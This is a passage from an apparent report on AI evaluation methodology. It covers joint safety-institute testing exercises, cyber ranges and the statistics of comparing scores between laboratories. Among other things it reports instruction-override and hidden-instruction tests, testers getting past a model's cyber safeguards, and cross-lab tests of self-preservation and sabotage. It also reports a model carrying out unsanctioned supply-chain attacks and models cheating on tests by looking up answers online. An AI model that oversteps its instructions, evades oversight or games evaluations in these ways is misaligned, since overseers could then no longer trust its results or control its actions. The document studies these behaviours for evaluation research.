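The members agreed on more of the procedure before the second exercise, which they presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger part, which concerned safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities. Singapore's institute used Moonshot to give up to 699 prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts asked for help with crimes, privacy violations and copyright infringement, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Members translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A third model graded the answers, then people at the participating institutes graded them.

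Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human graders judged 81 unacceptable. The automated grader rejected 41 of these and no others. Institutes that all relied on this grader would have agreed on a failure rate of about 10%, when the human graders found about 20%. The true gap may be larger, because the human graders could see the automated grades while they worked.

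The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by the UK. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and on an internal French benchmark. It ran each item ten times, for 800 runs on Cybench in English and Korean and 130,000 on the French items. Other members then studied the records in Inspect and concluded that common prompts and software had saved much of the time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their results.

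The members saved time, but they did so by removing the kind of differences that had exposed the fault in Singapore's first score. When one institute runs every test, a mistake in its software affects all the results, and there is no second score to check them against.

Australia and Japan repeated part of Singapore's work by running the Mandarin and Japanese prompts themselves, with the same settings but on slightly different computing set-ups. Japan reported that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But Japan graded these answers automatically, while the joint results for safeguards rely on human grading of Singapore's runs. A difference between Japan's results and the joint results could come from the runs or the grading, so these figures don't show how closely the institutes agreed.

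The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The European Commission announced the results in July 2025 in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both halves of the exercise, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity.

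Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks. It used Moonshot to run two agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were the same as in the second exercise, except that Hindi was added and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. The other institutes graded the results in their own languages, and France and South Korea also tried variations of the test. On average, one agent behaved safely in 46% of tasks and the other in 23%.

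Those scores reflect both safety and skill. When an ordinary task contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agents were often safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi results suspected that this was because the agents were worse at following the malicious instruction in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

### Changing one setting at a time

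The UK led the cybersecurity half of the third exercise. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models with public weights, identified in the published results only as Model E and Model F. They used the 40 tasks in Cybench and 79 in Intercode, an easier set of security puzzles. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Python and Bash, the command language of Linux systems. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, to 0.7.

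Each institute then changed different settings and held the rest constant. Between them they tried temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, two alternative prompts, the removal of the Python or Bash tools, and a limit of 5 million tokens. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

To separate the effects of these changes, the analysts used HiBayES, a statistical framework from the British institute. In outline, and on the log-odds scale that such models normally use, they fitted

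$$y \sim \text{BetaBinomial}(n, p, \phi), \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + b_{\text{task}} + m + s + (m \times \text{temperature})$$

Here $y$ is the number of successes in $n$ attempts at one task, and $p$ is the average chance of success. The parameter $\phi$ lets results vary more than coin tosses with a fixed chance would. The term $b_{\text{task}}$ is the difficulty of the task, which the statistical model estimates partly from other tasks in the same benchmark. The effects of the AI model and the settings are $m$ and $s$, and the last term allows temperature to affect the two AI models differently.

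The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In the baseline runs for the prompt comparison, Model E solved an average of 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Model E was probably better, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly. Changing the prompt or removing one kind of tool had no statistically significant effect. Higher temperatures lowered Model E's scores and made little difference to Model F's. The summary of key findings swaps the two models on this last point, but the detailed analysis consistently shows the decline in Model E.

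This does not show that procedure hardly matters. Models fail more tasks on Cybench than on Intercode because Cybench is harder, which has no bearing on whether two evaluators would agree. In ICRCCM, the heat radiation reaching the ground likewise differed far more between the tropics and the subarctic winter than between codes, but the project existed to study the differences between codes.

Some of the effects that were not statistically significant were fairly large. Model E's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when it was prompted to reason explicitly, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% when its prompt included a worked example. Both drops exceed 5 points, about as large as the gap that led three institutes to look for faults in 2024. Seah and colleagues warn that the uncertainty ranges were too wide to rule out effects of this size.

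Removing a tool was a mild change because Python and Bash stayed installed on the test machine. A model without the Python tool could run Python through Bash, and a model without Bash could run commands through Python. The scores did not reflect how much extra work this took. On Intercode, removing the Python tool multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F. With a tighter token limit, the same change would probably have lowered the scores much more.

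A higher temperature harmed only Model E. Model F's other settings prevented it from choosing very unlikely tokens, while Model E had no such restriction, and Seah and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference. Two evaluators could both report a temperature of 1.15 and still have run their models under quite different conditions.

### Tasks solved only some of the time

Repeated attempts at the same task often had different outcomes. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks (57%), and Model E did so on 39 (49%). Model F's score would therefore be 57 percentage points higher if a task counted as solved after one success in ten attempts than if all ten had to succeed.

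The same figures give a rough idea of how far apart two evaluators could be by chance alone. Suppose that Model F had even odds on each of those 45 tasks, which is the most variable case. Its score on a single pass through Intercode would then have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points:

$$\frac{\sqrt{45 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{79} \approx 0.042$$

If two institutes followed identical procedures and each attempted every task once, the difference between their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Ten attempts per task would reduce this to about 2. Evaluators therefore need repeated attempts before they can treat a gap of a few points as a disagreement. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty levelled off after about five attempts.

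### Why a finding about tokens may expire

The analysts used the completed runs to estimate how each would have ended under a lower token limit. At a limit of 500,000 tokens, for example, a run counted as a success only if the model had solved the task and used no more than that. On both benchmarks, the gains from raising the limit became small before 1 million tokens. Doubling the actual limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost nothing.

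That is much smaller than the improvement of up to 59% that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found on a cyber range when going from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The records of the third exercise contain a possible reason why its models gained so little from extra tokens.

| Behaviour in the baseline runs | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Failed Cybench runs that reached the token limit | 81% | 19% |
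| Failed Intercode runs that reached the token limit | 22% | 4% |
| Runs in which the model restated nearly the same plan | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Runs with the same tool call three or more times in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Failed runs that the model abandoned | under 10% | about 40% |

Model E often used up its tokens by repeating itself, and Model F often ended its attempts long before running out. A larger budget was therefore of little use to either. A model that switches approaches when one fails can benefit from the extra tokens, so the value of a larger budget depends partly on the model.

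*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The study ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same harness, prompts and budgets on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved tasks more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore hide part of the progress between generations.

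McFadyen and colleagues also reused UK AISI's earlier results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours to complete. UK AISI reports that no model it tested could finish the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. At the limits used in the joint exercise, none of those models would have finished, whatever its ability.

The two sets of results differ in more than the models used. Intercode's puzzles are much shorter than a 20-hour attack. McFadyen and colleagues also let a model replace old parts of its record with a summary so that it could keep working, and in some runs, including the cyber runs, they told it when an answer was wrong so that it could try again. These choices make extra tokens more useful, and they are reasonable in a cyber test because a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.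 The comparison across generations is the best evidence that the model itself matters, because only the model changed, but it did not include the cyber tests.

Findings about procedure stay valid longer in radiative transfer than in AI evaluation. The interval width that suited carbon dioxide in narrow-band models decades ago should still suit it, because the gas absorbs in the same way. But an evaluator who relied on the 2025 result and limited a 2026 model to 1 million tokens could badly underestimate its capabilities. Seah and colleagues anticipated this and advised evaluators to find the point of diminishing returns on a comparable model before each full test.

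UK AISI keeps a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, so that results remain comparable over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. The understatement isn't constant, because the limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which newer models are beginning to solve. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score. Two evaluators with different maximum budgets could then compare their results over the range they share.

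### Faults in the test environment

Problems with the test setup and task instructions caused some of the failures in the third exercise. One Intercode task required a file from the internet, but the test machine could not find the website. Both models failed all ten attempts, although the analysts could open the file in an ordinary browser. The instructions for another task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

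To estimate how common such problems were, the analysts searched the records for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. These figures could be too low, because the search misses faults that produce no error message, or too high, because it can count a timeout that the model caused by writing a slow program. A model could also work around many of the faults, so fixing them would not have turned every affected failure into a success.

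The analysts found these faults by reading the records of individual runs, which Seah and colleagues recommend for any task that models repeatedly fail. Comparing scores between institutes would have been a poor way to find them, because every institute that used the same Intercode files would have had the same wrong file name, and their low scores would have agreed. The doubled leaf area in RAMI's model of Wytham Woods was the same kind of shared error.

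The third exercise does not show how much the institutes would have disagreed. The three that ran the cyber tests started from a shared baseline, but the published results pool their work instead of comparing the institutes' baseline scores. Each institute then varied different settings, so none repeated another's experiment. The exercise measured how sensitive scores are to settings that the organisers chose to vary. Evaluators also disagree because of choices that nobody thinks to vary, such as the parser that contributed to Singapore's low score in 2024. If each institute had run the full baseline and published its scores separately, this part of the exercise would have been an intercomparison for little extra work.

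### The 2026 guidance

The network's next major joint product was written guidance, although the American and British institutes also went on to test one model, Kimi K3, together. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best practices for automated evaluation, aimed at independent evaluators who use existing tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* links the guidance to a members' meeting in Seoul.

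Much of the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, released it in January 2026 for comment until the end of March. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the recommendations preliminary and voluntary. The draft has three parts, on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guidance covers the first two, with more detail on elicitation, but leaves out the interpretation of results. It also refers readers elsewhere for guidance on testing agents, the subject of the third exercise.

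Its most important advice for comparing evaluators is to treat scoring separately from the production of answers. Evaluators should always score with the same criteria and graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may reflect only how strictly each evaluator graded. The choice of prompts and settings depends on the purpose. An evaluator comparing two prompts should hold the other settings constant. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should fit the prompt and settings to that model, as with the harness.

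Evaluators who can adjust the prompt may end up fitting it to the test items. The guidance therefore tells them to divide the items into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score only. This rule of thumb works for large tests but is awkward for small ones. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the final set would contain about 10. If a model solved half of them, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone would be about 16 percentage points, and only a very large disagreement between two evaluators could be detected. The network notes that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages.

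The guidance also advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy, in case a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. This check is useful, but it leads evaluators to search harder for mistakes when their scores differ from the developer's than when the two agree, which could make evaluators look more independent than they are. RAMI's feedback to outliers had the same effect. In both cases, the remedy is to publish first scores as well as any corrections. The guidance does ask evaluators to record every setting they tried and how each change affected the results.

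ICRCCM also fixed the inputs and let participants choose their methods. Evaluators who follow the network's advice on measuring capability would share the model, the items and the scoring, and choose their own prompts and settings. The parallel is weakest for scoring, because a radiation code outputs a number in watts per square metre that nobody has to grade. If the institutes shared a grader like the one in the Japanese test, their scores would be comparable but wrong.

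The network recommends checking automated graders against human judgement on a sample of answers. In a joint exercise, each institute's grader could also mark every institute's saved answers. Any difference between two graders' marks for the same answers would come from the grading. If one grader marked two institutes' answers differently, the cause would be either chance or a difference in how the institutes had run the model. The guidance already tells evaluators to keep full records of the model's outputs, so the institutes would not need to run the model again.

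## One AI model tested by more than one organisation

The institutes that tested Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 published their scores separately, and the gap between those scores revealed the difference in their parsers. In the best-documented cases since then, some pairs of organisations testing the same model published a single joint result, which left readers no separate scores to compare. Others worked independently but used different test items, so a difference between their scores could come from the items alone.

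### Joint tests with one set of results

The American and British institutes also tested unreleased models together in 2024. UK AISI published their joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The Claude evaluation covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. For the cyber tests, the American institute ran public puzzles and the British institute ran a different, partly private set. Each compared Claude with other models on its own items. Using different items let the institutes cover more ground than one could have alone, but it meant that neither institute's score could be used to check the other's.

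In July 2026 the same two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results a week after the model's release. One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

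The other test was The Last Ones, the British institute's 32-step cyber range. Within 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had earlier completed it in six and seven. The completion counts alone are fairly weak evidence of a gap, because two models with the same chance of finishing would produce a split at least as uneven as one in ten against six in ten about 6% of the time. The average steps and the ExploitBench scores are stronger evidence.

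The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so this difference probably mattered little. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability came from ExploitBench alone.

The two institutes shared the items and the procedure and published one result for each test, so readers can't tell how closely they would have agreed if they had worked separately. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on its own set of cyber tasks once Moonshot released the weights, which would add a second measurement, though on different items. If each institute had run ExploitBench with its own harness before they compared results, they would have had a small intercomparison of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

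### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and the ability to undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), invented facts and deceptive behaviour. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's tests.

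Most of these tests concerned alignment, or how a model tends to behave, rather than dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's tests of whether a model could carry out sabotage unnoticed came closest to measuring a dangerous capability. Neither company tested whether the other's models could help someone build a biological weapon.

The companies worked independently, with their own items and procedures. Each also ran its tests on its own models, so the exchange produced two rankings of both companies' models, one from each set of questions. OpenAI cautioned in its post that exact comparisons would be hard to make fairly, because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. This is an elicitation problem, since a company that has spent months with a model knows which prompts and tools suit it. An outsider without that knowledge could get a lower score from the same model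 on the same test items.

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic could have measured how much a developer's knowledge of its own model raises the model's score. If OpenAI had given Anthropic a sample of its test items, both companies could have scored Claude Opus 4 on them without seeing each other's results. The difference between their scores would have been an estimate of the effect.

### GPT-6 Astra, tested inside and outside OpenAI

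OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cyberattacks, a level above "High". OpenAI's report on the model's testing, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives two ways a model can qualify for this rating. The first is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

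OpenAI ran its own tests and also published results from two outside organisations. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on cyberattacks, and SecureBio, a non-profit, tested it on biology. UK AISI tested the model separately. The table pairs each outside result with the nearest result from OpenAI.

| Subject of the tests | OpenAI's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | 100% on ExploitBench; 39.0% on a version built from recent flaws | Irregular: 86 of 226 challenges (38%) |
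| Attacking fully hardened targets | Successful attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular: no successful attacks |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | 48.4%, or 63.5% after adjusting for refusals | SecureBio: 57.8% after leaving out refusals |
| Staying within instructions | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI: more unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models |

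The items differ in every row, so none of these pairs shows whether a second organisation would have reproduced OpenAI's score. The 39.0% that noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for the recent flaws is close to Irregular's 38% only by coincidence, since OpenAI's version of ExploitBench covers flaws in a JavaScript engine, while Irregular's challenges also include phones and cloud databases. The figures in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* match those in the system card because both publications describe the same tests, so they count as one measurement.

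OpenAI and the two government institutes all ran ExploitBench, so it could provide a true pair of results, but they would first need to agree on the scoring. For each flaw, OpenAI credits the model with everything it achieved across five attempts. The institutes reported 41 samples for Kimi K3, which suggests one attempt at each of the 41 flaws. A model that fully exploits a flaw in one attempt out of three, on average, will get full credit about 87% of the time with five attempts and 33% with one. OpenAI also changed its scoring between the cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which raised scores slightly.

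The disagreement about hardened targets matters more, because OpenAI's definition of "Critical" depends on them. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, told it what to attack and left it to work. After 29 hours it broke into a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's defences within 12 hours.

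Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, and the model never succeeded against a fully hardened target. This result may differ from OpenAI's because Irregular's procedure brought out less of the model's ability, because its targets were harder, or because the two organisations define "hardened" differently. Irregular can't simply repeat OpenAI's test, because OpenAI withheld the names of its targets, some of which may still be vulnerable. Irregular could still check whether its procedure limited the model by rerunning its own hardest challenges with web access and more helper agents.

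The two findings about Astra in the last row of the table can both be correct, although they appear to conflict. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found in its own simulations that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model may behave better on ordinary work but worse in one kind of situation, just as a radiation code may be accurate in the tropics but inaccurate in subarctic winter. Each organisation would have to run the other's scenarios to show whether the scenarios or the procedures explain the difference.

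### A hardened network with a faulty router

UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, bears more directly on the second condition for "Critical". The test, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026), used the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps as the network of a fictional research company. The model has no login and starts on a machine that can reach the network. It has to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the company's research systems.

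Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. At 95% confidence, a perfect record in 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 76%, and its true rate could be lower if the unfinished runs were going badly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

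UK AISI said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached "Critical". The institute designed the items and the procedure itself, so its agreement with OpenAI is stronger evidence than a rerun of OpenAI's tests would have been. However, the institute already knew OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had published in September. The agreement also covers only the rating, because OpenAI and the institute did not score the same items and their measurements cannot be shown to agree from this result.

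The institute disclosed that a wrongly configured router let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, which the designers had meant as a barrier. The scores therefore come from an easier network than the institute intended to build.

This complicates comparison with a later test. If another institute corrects the router and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in six of 12 runs, the lower score could come from the harder network, weaker elicitation, or both. If the institute instead copies the range with the faulty router, it will probably reproduce both the perfect score and the error.

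The error matters less for the comparison among the three OpenAI models. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same faulty router, it failed despite that advantage, so the newer models are better at attacking this network. The size of the improvement is less certain, because part of it may be skill at finding the shortcut.

UK AISI could measure the effect by running GPT-6.2 Astra on both versions of the network. OpenAI effectively made this kind of comparison when it moved Astra's attack from the incomplete browser to the official release. Based on the median cost per run, 12 more runs would cost about $2,000 in model usage. The institute could also check the existing run records to see which successes depended on the disguised traffic.

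Even with the router corrected, the range would differ from a real company's network in other ways. Its machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. The institute had turned off one of Windows' defences for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the newest security patches. A second evaluator could reasonably make different choices on each of these points and get a different score.

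### Why a second test can give a different result

When two organisations run the same items and get different scores, they have to find out why. The evidence from these cases points to five main causes: chance, changed model versions, different safeguards, setup errors and different elicitation methods.

Chance is a large factor in cyber ranges, because each run is expensive and evaluators make only a few. If two evaluators make $n_1$ and $n_2$ attempts and the model's true success rate is $p$, the difference between their observed rates has a standard deviation of

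$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

If a model's true success rate is 30% and two evaluators each make ten attempts, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates is about 20 percentage points. They would need roughly 170 attempts each to reduce it to 5 points. Reports of the British institute's tests of GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones differ by less than this. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two successes in ten attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives three. The figures may come from separate runs, or one may be a reporting error, but a difference of one success in ten would not be evidence that the test had changed.

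Changed model versions are harder to spot, because a company can update a model without renaming it. UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and the later one in six. Two equally capable versions would differ by that much more than a third of the time. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had completed, in three of ten attempts, so the improvement was probably real. Two evaluators could therefore both report a score for "Claude Mythos Preview" after testing different weights. OpenAI warns in its system card that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Evaluators can rule out a version change as the cause of a disagreement only if the developer gives them an exact version identifier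 and keeps that version available.

Safeguards can lower a score when a model refuses to answer or a filter blocks its work. On OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which asks about errors in biology experiments, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% with refusals counted as failures and 63.5% after an adjustment for them. If the adjustment leaves out refused questions, as SecureBio's does, the model refused about 24% of the questions. Two evaluators could therefore collect identical answers and publish scores 15 points apart because they treat refusals differently.

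Many developers also give testers a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained not to refuse. This stops refusals from causing differences between results, but it may introduce a new difference because the extra training can change other behaviour too. On one of OpenAI's protein-prediction tests, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. An evaluator should report which version it tested, which safeguards were on and how often the model refused.

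Setup errors include the faulty router in Zero Energy and the incomplete browser that OpenAI first gave to Astra. They can also affect grading. In its earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models try to find flaws in browser software. OpenAI later found that the grader did not reliably show whether the model had found the intended flaw, and added an AI agent to check. A second evaluator who still used the original grader would get different scores from the same attacks. Sometimes a setup error prevents a measurement. After UK AISI's testers got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

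The last cause is elicitation, which can change a score substantially, as raising the token limit on cyber ranges showed. It can also affect tests that do not measure dangerous capabilities, such as ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model must work out how to succeed in unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on this test. Suppose a second laboratory ran the same model with a harness not fitted to it and measured 70%.

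If two organisations reported different scores for the same model, the gap would look like a failed reproduction, although both scores could be valid measurements of different things. Anyone comparing models across publications has to know which setup produced each score.

AI models also sometimes cheat on tests, as UK AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which no radiation code does.

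Evaluators can separate several of these causes by exchanging procedures. Suppose laboratory A measures 60% and laboratory B measures 40% on the same items, with the same model version and safeguards and enough attempts to rule out chance. Each could then run the other's harness and prompts on its own computers. If B gets about 60% with A's harness and prompts, the harness and prompts explain the gap. If B still gets 40%, the cause is more likely to be the test environment, the grading or the access the developer provided.

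## Comparing results when test items are secret

Two laboratories can exchange procedures only if both can run the same items. Many dangerous-capability evaluations use sealed items, which evaluators withhold from developers, or items that nobody outside the organisation may see.

ICRCCM's organisers could safely publish their atmospheric profiles, because nobody can do harm with a table of temperatures and humidities. Anyone with a radiation code could therefore repeat the work. Some developers tuned their codes to line-by-line results, but a sceptic could catch this by inventing a new profile and running both the code and a line-by-line model on it.

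### Two reasons for secrecy

One reason to keep test items secret is contamination. Published items can enter the data that companies use to train later models, and a model that has trained on the answers will score higher than it would on new items. A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test, even for items published after the model's training ended. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task this way and one in which o3 did. The models found write-ups that people had posted after the original hacking contests.

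The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping the questions, the answers or both private. Hiding only the answers, as RAMI's on-line checker does with its reference results, gives weaker protection in AI because a developer can work out its own answers to the published questions and train a model on them.

The other reason to keep test items secret is the risk of misuse. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may need detailed questions and answers about how to make one. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, says that evaluators cannot safely release such material to the public. The same goes for a collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

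Test items are kept from AI developers to prevent contamination and from attackers to prevent misuse. An AI company with good security may be a suitable recipient for a dangerous item, because it needs to know what its model can do. But it is also the recipient most likely to spoil a harmless item, by training on it. If AI companies swapped test sets, they could therefore avoid misuse and still ruin the tests.

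The reasons for secrecy also last for different lengths of time. Evaluators can publish a harmless item once they have stopped using it. They can often publish an item about a software flaw once the maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. Items that contain instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous need to stay secret indefinitely.

### What separate item sets cost

If each laboratory keeps its items to itself, their scores will differ partly because one set is harder than the other. The size of this effect follows from a formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If a model makes $K$ attempts at each of $n$ items, the variance of its average score is

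$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between items, which comes from some items being harder than others. The variance within items, $\sigma_w^2$, comes from the model solving an item on one attempt and failing it on another. Making more attempts per item reduces only the second term.

Suppose two laboratories test the same model, each with 79 items and ten attempts per item, and the model succeeds about 60% of the time. Each attempt scores 0 or 1, so the variance of a single attempt is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Assume this variance splits equally, with 0.12 between items and 0.12 within them. Averaging over each item's ten attempts reduces the within-item variance to 0.012.

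With separate sets, both kinds of variance affect both scores. The scores are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.12 + 0.012}{79}} = \sqrt{0.00334} \approx 0.058$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this standard error, or about 11.3 percentage points. Two laboratories with equally good procedures would get scores within 11.3 points of each other 95% of the time, so a smaller gap would not be evidence that they disagree.

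If the laboratories share the items, a hard item lowers both scores equally and its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. Only the variance within items remains:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{shared}} = \sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.012}{79}} = \sqrt{0.000304} \approx 0.017$$

The margin is now about 3.4 points. A gap of 6.5 points, like the one that led Singapore's institute to examine its parser in 2024, would be detectable on shared items but indistinguishable from chance on separate sets of this size.

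The same formulas give the margins for other designs.

| Items per laboratory | Attempts per item | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 79, shared | 10 | 3.4 |
| 79, shared | 1 | 10.8 |
| 79, separate | 10 | 11.3 |
| 79, separate | unlimited | 10.8 |
| 869, separate | 10 | 3.4 |
| 20, shared | 10 | 6.8 |
| 8, shared | 10 | 10.7 |

Extra attempts hardly improve precision when the laboratories use separate items. To match the precision of 79 shared items, each laboratory would need 869 of its own, and few organisations could write that many good cyber or biology tasks. But eight shared items give a slightly more precise comparison than 79 separate ones. Laboratories evidently don't have to reveal a whole test set to learn something about each other's procedures, although eight items cover very little of a skill and the normal approximation is rough for so few.

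The calculation assumes that the laboratories test the same version of the model, that their attempts are independent, and that the separate sets are random draws from one pool. In practice each laboratory usually writes its own items, with its own idea of what counts as hard. The two sets can then differ in average difficulty, and adding more items will not remove that difference, so 11.3 points is optimistic.

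The shared margin also assumes that each item is equally hard under both procedures. This would not hold if, for example, one laboratory's tools helped mostly with web attacks and the other's with cryptography. If the two laboratories' success rates on individual items have a correlation of 0.9, the margin for a conclusion about the whole pool grows to 4.8 points. The margin for whether they agree on just these 79 items stays at about 3.4 points.

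The equal split of the variance is a reasonable guess. In the third joint exercise, between 39 and 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks had mixed outcomes, depending on the model. Even if a model had a 50% chance of solving each of those tasks, the variance within items would be only 0.12 to 0.14. The true figure is probably lower, which would make shared items look even better and separate items look worse.

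Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a similar example for two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model attempts each problem once and the analysis ignores that both faced the same problems, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, as does averaging over many attempts. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared models rather than laboratories, but the statistics are the same.

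### A trusted body holds the items

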